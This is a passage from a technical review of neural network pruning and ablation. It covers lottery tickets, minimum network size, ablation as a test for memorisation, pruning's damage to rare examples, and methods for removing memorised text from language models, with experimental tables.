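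| Width | Weights in the network | Share still needed, % | Weights still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × | 23,920 | 70.6 | 16,900 |
| 0.5 × | 125,600 | 50.7 | 63,700 |
| Normal | 266,200 | 43.3 | 115,300 |
| 2 × | 592,400 | 39.0 | 231,000 |
| 5 × | 1,931,000 | 32.2 | 621,800 |

The share of weights that could be removed grew from 29% to 68%, but the number of weights still needed grew 37-fold. If training had always produced the same core of about 115,300 weights, the widest network would have needed only 6% of its weights. In residual networks on CIFAR-10, the share still needed was between 53% and 55% at every width. Casper and colleagues also found that widening a network adds both necessary and removable units.

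Schoots and colleagues trained all the fully connected networks to the same loss. The smallest reached it with 23,920 weights, but the largest couldn't lose more than about two-thirds of its weights, which left it with 26 times as many as the smallest started with. The size of a network after ablation is therefore a very poor estimate of the smallest network that could learn the task. A better way of choosing which weights to remove might have left fewer, as Schoots and colleagues point out, since some small weights are crucial and some large ones are not.

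The share of a network that can be removed also depends on how it was trained. With the same architecture and images, a convolutional network of normal width needed 43% of its weights after training with Adam, but only 29% after training with Adagrad, a related method.

### Why a large network may be easier to train

If a network can lose most of its weights after training, it might seem wasteful to have trained them all. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that the extra weights improve the chances of a lucky start. According to their hypothesis, a large network with random weights contains a much smaller one that could, if trained alone, match the whole network's accuracy in no more training steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket, and find it like this:

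1. Save the random starting weights and train the network.
2. Remove the smallest weights, for example 20% of them.
3. Return the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
4. Train again, and repeat the cycle until the network is small enough.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.10 and ends at 0.50, while another starts at 0.30 and ends at 0.02. The procedure removes the second weight and returns the first to 0.10. After seven rounds, each removing 20% of the remaining weights, about 21% are left (0.8⁷).

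In a digit classifier with 266,000 weights, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on images held back from training) 38% sooner than the full network. Tickets matched the full network's accuracy until only about 3.6% of the weights remained. Frankle and Carbin then gave the same subnetworks new random starting weights. At 21% of the original size, these took 2.5 times as long as the tickets to reach their lowest loss, and their accuracy was half a percentage point lower. The starting values therefore mattered as well as the pattern of connections. These values were not already close to the trained ones, because the tickets' weights moved further in training than other weights did.

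A winning ticket is a smaller network within the large one that could learn to perform as well, but Frankle and Carbin could find it only by training the large network first. They conjectured, but did not test, that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. If each candidate had an independent 1% chance of a good start, the chance of at least one good start would be 63% with 100 candidates and 99% with 500. Real subnetworks overlap, so their chances are not independent.

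Liu and colleagues disputed the importance of the starting values. They removed the smallest 80% of the weights from two networks and retrained the remaining weights on CIFAR-10 at two initial learning rates. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Network | Learning rate | Original starting values | New random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.75 | 92.07 |
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.74 | 93.72 |
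| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 90.92 | 89.71 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 91.83 | 91.69 |

The original values helped only at the lower learning rate. Networks with new random values did better at the higher rate than either version did at the lower rate. The advantage of a winning ticket therefore came partly from poor training settings.

Frankle and Carbin confirmed that a similar network, VGG-19, could lose 80% of its weights and restart from random values without harm. When they removed more weights, the starting values did matter. They found winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights by raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training, and the same subnetworks did much worse with new random values. Later work also qualified the hypothesis. According to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), researchers don't in general know of subnetworks that match the full network from random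 starting weights, but they have found them after briefly training the whole network. A large network may therefore be most useful early in training.

The benefit of starting large also depends on what researchers remove. Liu and colleagues cut 60% of the convolutional weights from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and after retraining it scored 76.1%, almost the same as the intact network. A network with the same sparse connections, trained from random weights, reached at most 74.9% even with extra training, so starting large helped. But when they left out three whole blocks, the smaller network trained from random weights reached 76.2%, as good as the full ResNet-50, so starting large was unnecessary.

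### Training a range of sizes

The direct way to find out whether a smaller network could learn a task is to train some:

1. Choose a range of sizes, including the size that the ablation suggests is enough.
2. Train each size from several random starts, and look for a good learning rate for each.
3. Give small networks enough training. An epoch costs less in a small network, so equal epochs and equal computation are different budgets.
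4. Compare the results on new data, and take the smallest size that comes within a margin chosen in advance.

Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, tested how many hidden units a network needs to distinguish two handwritten digits. Each network had one hidden layer with between 2 and 64 units. Four units were enough to tell 0 from 1 reliably. Telling 1 from 7 or 5 from 6 took about ten, and telling 4 from 9 took between 12 and 24. Networks near the minimum size gave very different results from one random start to another, so a single run could have made the minimum seem too low or too high.

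Kumar also pruned the trained networks without retraining them. In the 24-unit network for 4 and 9, removing 95% of the weights hardly changed the score. That left about 940 weights, little more than the 785 of a single unit. Yet networks with fewer than 12 units did badly on this task. The surviving weights were spread over all 24 units, which all still responded. A network may therefore need many units even if it needs very few of its weights.

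Zhang and colleagues trained residual networks of five depths, which provides a comparison for larger networks. This table shows the networks' error rates, in percent, when trained with batch normalisation and weight decay.

| Layers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.5 | 31.5 |
| 34 | 5.1 | 27.2 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| 101 | 5.3 | 22.9 |
| 152 | 4.7 | 22.6 |

Increasing depth from 18 to 152 layers lowered the error rate by only 0.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, or 80 of the 10,000 test images. On ImageNet, the error rate fell by 8.9 points, and 101 layers were enough for almost all of that improvement. Most of the reset experiments used networks without batch normalisation or weight decay, which were much less accurate, with an error rate of 31.9% for ResNet-152 on ImageNet. But the gap between 18 and 152 layers was 9.2 points without the two methods, close to the 8.9 points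 with them, so poor training does not explain the benefit of depth on ImageNet, the harder task.

Shrinking every layer by the same share can make the smallest adequate network look larger than it is. When Liu and colleagues used an automatic method to remove 60% of VGG-16's filters, the method kept nearly all the filters in layers 2–6 but fewer than 100 of the 512 in each of the last four layers. Networks with such uneven layer sizes, trained from random weights, performed as well as evenly shrunk networks while using a fifth as many parameters. Ablation and pruning can therefore suggest which layer sizes to try, though they can't show whether a network with those sizes will learn. The saving in parameters was often absent in residual networks, where the automatic method removed a similar share of every layer.

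The main drawback of the direct test is that it requires many training runs, while an ablation requires none. Kumar's comparison of 11 sizes on five tasks, with three random starts each, took 165 training runs, and the search for a learning rate covered another 66 combinations. That is easy with networks this small. Suppose the computation needed to train a large network is proportional to its number of weights, and a researcher tries the full size, a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth. Training each size once takes 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 1.94 times as much computation as training the full network once. With three random starts and five learning rates for every size, the total is about 29 times as much.

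The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) notes that offering a language model in several sizes traditionally meant a separate large training run for each. PLaMo's developers instead pruned a larger model and retrained it. The resulting model, with 8 billion parameters, did better than two earlier ones of that size with much less training, not counting the training of the larger model. This comparison doesn't show how well a small model could have done with a longer training run of its own.

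The answer can also depend on the test images. Kumar covered a random patch of 7 by 7 pixels in each image of a 4 or a 9. The 24-unit networks, which were large enough for clean images, had an average F1 score of 0.847, compared with 0.860 for 48 units and 0.862 for 64. If the task includes damaged images, some of the units that looked superfluous on clean images are useful.

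## Judging whether a network has overfitted or memorised

A network can be much larger than its task needs without having overfitted. Spare units are not evidence that it is more accurate on training data than on new data. On CIFAR-10, most of ResNet-152's blocks could be removed with little loss of accuracy, yet the full network had a lower error rate on new images than the four shallower networks that Zhang and colleagues trained.

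In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern when they trained residual networks of several widths on CIFAR-10. They removed as many of the smallest weights as they could without sharply raising the training loss. The wider networks kept more weights in total but could lose a larger share of them, and they also made fewer errors on new images. In some experiments, though, the test loss falls, rises and falls again as networks get wider, a pattern called double descent.

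### Networks trained on random labels

If the labels on the training images are random, a network can fit them only by memorising which label goes with which image. Morcos and colleagues used this to test whether memorising networks react differently to ablation. They shuffled some or all of the labels among the images, which kept each label as common as before. With ten equally common classes, about 10% of the images still have the right label after a complete shuffle.

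They did this with the MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then set more and more units to zero in ten random orders. They removed units from every layer of the digit network, but only from the last three layers of the two convolutional networks. They measured accuracy on the training images because no network can predict random labels for new images.

Every accuracy curve started near 100% and fell to chance. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true labels. But networks with a larger share of shuffled labels didn't always lose accuracy sooner than those with a smaller share, so the method is better at detecting memorisation than at measuring how much there is.

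Adding random noise to all the units at once gave the same result in the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, so the fragility isn't limited to the loss of single units.

Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule. In a hypothetical example, a network of 100 units needs 30 of them to apply a rule, but 90 to store a list of labels. A randomly chosen unit is then three times as likely to be needed for the list as for the rule.

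Random labels are an extreme case, so the researchers also trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with its true labels, using the same architecture but different starting weights, data orders and learning rates. The five networks that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. This extends the result to ordinary training, though differences in learning rate may have affected both robustness and generalisation.

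### Choosing when to stop training

Morcos and colleagues compared many networks by reducing each curve to the area under it. If a network's accuracy is 100, 98, 90, 60 and 10% after removing 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its units, joining the points with straight lines gives an average height of about 76%. A more fragile network, with accuracies of 100, 70, 40, 20 and 10% at the same points, averages about 46%.

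They proposed using this area to decide when to stop training. In a digit network, the area began to shrink when training loss and test loss began to diverge, which is when one would want to stop. In a CIFAR-10 network, the area and the test loss had a rank correlation of −0.728 during training.

They also tried using this area to choose training settings. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks with 96 different settings, the area and test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.914. When they picked the setting with the largest area from 48 chosen at random, it had the best test accuracy of the 48 in 13% of cases and was among the best five in 83%. Random picks would achieve this in about 2% and 10% of cases. On average, the chosen setting's test accuracy was one percentage point below the best.

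These are strong results for a method that needs no test data, but the correlation may partly reflect poor training in general, because test accuracy is low both in networks that have overfitted and in networks that never learned the task well. Morcos and colleagues present both uses as proofs of principle on simple datasets. Morcos and Barrett (2018) go further in a summary for general readers, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, and write that the method can evaluate whether a network is using memorisation to "cheat". That claim is too strong for a single network, because other things also change the curve.

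### Dropout and batch normalisation

Morcos and colleagues trained networks to classify digits with 10, 20 or 30% dropout, using either true labels or completely shuffled ones. All the networks kept nearly their full training accuracy until the share of units removed reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that, accuracy fell much faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels than in those trained on true labels.

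A memorising network can withstand dropout by storing the same information in several units, but training encourages only as many copies as the dropout rate requires. If a researcher removes 20% of the units from a network trained with 30% dropout, the network may therefore look robust even if it has memorised everything. The ablation is informative only if it removes a share of units well above the dropout rate.

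CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch normalisation were consistently more robust to ablation than networks trained without it, and their units were less class-selective. A difference between two ablation curves is therefore hard to interpret if only one of the networks has batch normalisation.

### Fragile without overfitting

Small networks can be fragile without having overfitted. When Schoots and colleagues trained narrow and wide networks on digits to the same loss, the narrow ones needed a larger share of their weights. A harder task can also make a network more fragile. For example, resetting one block of ResNet-50 did more harm on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

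Kuhn and colleagues tested how much the link between robustness and generalisation depends on such differences. They trained 324 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the smallest share of weights each could keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%. They compared this share with the gap between training and test error. For comparison, they also used a measure that takes more computation and is based on margins, the distances between training examples and the point where the network would change its answer.

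The table uses the same score as Chatterji and colleagues' comparison, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means a random one.

| What differed between the networks | Share of weights needed | Margins |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Dropout rate only | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Depth only | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Width only | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Altered copies of training images only | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay only | 0.00 | 0.08 |

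A score of 0.65 means that pruning ranked about 82% of the pairs correctly. But most of this success came from dropout, which makes networks robust and also helps them generalise. Among networks that differed only in weight decay, pruning did no better than chance. On a statistical test for a direct causal link, pruning scored 0.03 and margins scored 0.18, so robustness probably accompanies good generalisation more than it causes it.

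Pruning did better on networks that showed double descent, where it scored 0.36 for predicting test loss and margins scored 0.13. For predicting test error, pruning scored 0.13 and margins scored 0.43.

### When a test set is better

If labelled data that the network hasn't seen is available, testing on it is a more direct way to check for overfitting than ablation. With 1,000 examples, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or about one percentage point. An ablation curve has no fixed threshold that separates overfitted networks from the rest.

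Ablation is more useful when labelled examples are too scarce to set any aside, or when the test examples may have been in the training data. Even then, the researcher needs something to compare the ablation curve with, such as earlier stages of the same training run or other networks with the same architecture, dropout rate and normalisation.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how sharply an image-generating model's loss bends when the input image changes slightly. Memorisation sets in when this curvature begins to differ between training and validation images, so the method still needs images the model wasn't trained on. The curvature doesn't show how often the model will copy a particular image.

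### Looking for the memorised examples

A test set can reveal overfitting, but it can't show where in the network the memorised examples are stored. Many researchers believed they were in the last layers. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) tested this by randomly mislabelling 10% of the training images. A mislabelled image counts as memorised if the network predicts its wrong label.

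Researchers trained networks on data with some wrong labels, then reset single layers to their weights from earlier in training. The networks learned most of the wrong labels only after about epoch 30, yet resetting the final layers to their weights from before then hardly lowered accuracy on those labels.

They then reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the others and retrained the layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the information must have survived in the frozen layers. This is a strong version of the recovery test because the retraining data contains no examples of the lost skill. A failure to recover would be less informative, because recovery can fade as retraining continues. Retraining one layer of a digit network brought back over 70% of the wrong labels partway through,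 but fewer than 10% by the end.

Finally, Maini and colleagues looked for single units. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 clean images, they removed the unit that mattered most to that image and least to the others, and repeated this until the network's answer changed. On average, they had to remove 5.1 units for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a clean one. The units were scattered over many layers, which were much the same for both kinds of image.

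They conclude that a few units hold each memorised example, but the number may be low for another reason. A dog labelled "lorry" resembles thousands of correctly labelled dogs, so almost any disturbance to the network may change the answer back to "dog", wherever the memory is stored.

The count is still useful for finding labelling errors. A random mislabelled image needed fewer removals than a random clean one about 89% of the time. Two existing methods, based on how early a network learns an image and how easily the network forgets it, scored 87% and 93%.

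Maini and colleagues also trained networks in which some units were always active and others were active only for particular training images. After training, they removed all the image-specific units.

| Accuracy before and after removal, % | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images with wrong labels | 99.3 → 3.1 | 100 → 0.1 | 99.6 → 1.4 |
| Training images with true labels | 99.9 → 90.8 | 100 → 99.2 | 99.9 → 95.8 |
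| New images | 79.3 → 82.7 | 99.0 → 99.3 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on new images rose by 3.4 points while accuracy on the wrong labels fell sharply. Together, these changes are better evidence of overfitting than a gain in test accuracy alone. The result shows that training can confine memorisation to chosen units, but it doesn't show that ordinary training does so. Ordinary networks with a similar amount of dropout still memorised 99.5% of the wrong labels.

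Most of the clean images that the CIFAR-10 network lost were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset. Removing memorisation can therefore also remove correct answers about rare cases.

### Damage to rare examples

Pruning has a similar effect, which doesn't show up in average accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each of several pruning levels. They removed the smallest weights gradually during training so the remaining weights could adjust.

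For each of the 1,000 classes, they tested whether pruning had changed accuracy by significantly more or less than the average. They also found the most common answer for each of 50,000 images among 30 pruned networks and among 30 intact ones, and counted the images for which the two answers differed. The intact networks averaged 76.68% accuracy.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, % | Classes affected | Images with a different answer |
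|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| None removed, weights stored less precisely | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |

At the significance level used, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance. Storing the weights less precisely barely changed accuracy, but it still changed the answer for 2,019 images. The results for 30% pruning are therefore close to what one would expect if pruning did no real damage. At 70% pruning, the damage is clearly uneven, although average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger.

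The images with changed answers were harder even for the intact networks, which got about 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images and 9% of the others. They also judged that 44% of these images required telling apart very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others.

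Hooker and colleagues infer that networks use much of their apparent spare capacity for rare and difficult examples. On CIFAR-10, an easier task, removing 90% of the weights significantly affected only two of the ten classes. Pruning removes some useful information along with memorised errors. The pruned ImageNet networks also did worse on damaged pictures. With 90% of their weights removed, they lost 40% of the intact networks' accuracy on images with one kind of camera noise.

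### Deleting memorised text from language models

Language models can reproduce passages from their training data word for word, which raises privacy and copyright problems. Researchers have therefore tried to remove the memorised text and keep everything else.

How well this works depends on the text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small models on children's stories and repeated 100 of the stories 128 times. In other models, they repeated stories with strings of random tokens attached. They then removed the neurons most responsible for the repeated text. Removing the neurons for the random strings harmed predictions on new stories less than removing those for the natural text. A model can predict an ordinary story partly with the features it uses for other stories, so its memory of that story is hard to separate from its general ability to predict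 stories.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed directions in the weights instead of neurons. Moving the weights raises the loss steeply in some directions, called sharp, and hardly at all in others, called flat. A direction that matters for many texts is sharp on average, but one that matters only for reciting a single passage is nearly flat on average, even though it is sharp for that passage.

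They split each weight matrix into components, estimated the average curvature of each, and deleted the flattest. They kept just enough of the sharpest components to make up a set share of the total curvature. For example, if five components have curvatures of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5, keeping at least 60% means keeping only the first two. They applied this 60% rule to two of the three MLP matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2 7B.

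| Test of OLMo-2 7B | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages exactly | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Completing memorised historical quotations exactly | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| The same kind of question with a source text (TriviaQA) | 76.0 | 72.0 |
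| Science questions with a relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |

The edit removed most of the recitation, but it also lowered the model's mathematics score by about a third and its scores on factual questions by up to a quarter. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% of its original value on naming the heads of companies, but hardly changed on some common kinds of fact.

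In one mathematics problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Exact calculation may depend on specialised directions that few texts use, and Merullo and colleagues don't conclude that the model had memorised its arithmetic. The gain on true-or-false expressions also calls for caution, because in their published example the edited model reaches the right answer through two wrong steps.

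An earlier method uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to switch off. It preserved more mathematical ability, scoring 61.0%, but left 60% of the quotations intact because they weren't among its examples.

The curvature method worked better on an image classifier trained on data with 10% wrong labels. It cut the share of wrong labels the classifier reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. A network trained without wrong labels reached 77.2%.

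Much smaller removals can also stop recitation. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, estimated how much each weight in the Pythia models had contributed to learning 64 memorised passages. When they zeroed the highest-ranked weights anywhere in the model, most were in the table that turns tokens into numbers, and the model's general performance fell as fast as its recitation. After they excluded that table, zeroing two weights in every 100,000 stopped Pythia-1B from reciting the passages and raised its loss on other text by less than 0.1. In models with up to a billion parameters, disabling one attention head also stopped the recitation.

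This doesn't show that the other abilities survived. Eichin and colleagues measured the loss on a small set of control passages, and they acknowledge that the effects on other predictions are unclear. The average loss could hide damage to arithmetic or rare facts, like the damage found in OLMo-2. They also tested the removal on the same passages they had used to choose which weights to remove.

A model that no longer recites a passage may still contain traces of it. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) applied an existing weight-editing method to a model with nine memorised passages. The probability that the model would recite them fell about ten-thousandfold, and perplexity rose by a third. Yet a simple classifier using the model's internal values detected the memorisation as well as before. Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring suppressed text back.

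Ghosal and colleagues therefore propose preparing for the removal during training. In their small models, 70% of the MLP neurons were active for every text, and each document activated its own selection of the other 30%. Removing that 30% after training raised the loss on the repeated stories to about two-thirds of its level in a model that hadn't memorised them. Predictions on new stories stayed about as good as after ordinary training. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The method requires recognising copies of the same document during training. It still worked when up to 10% of the copies had the wrong identifier, but much less well at 50%.
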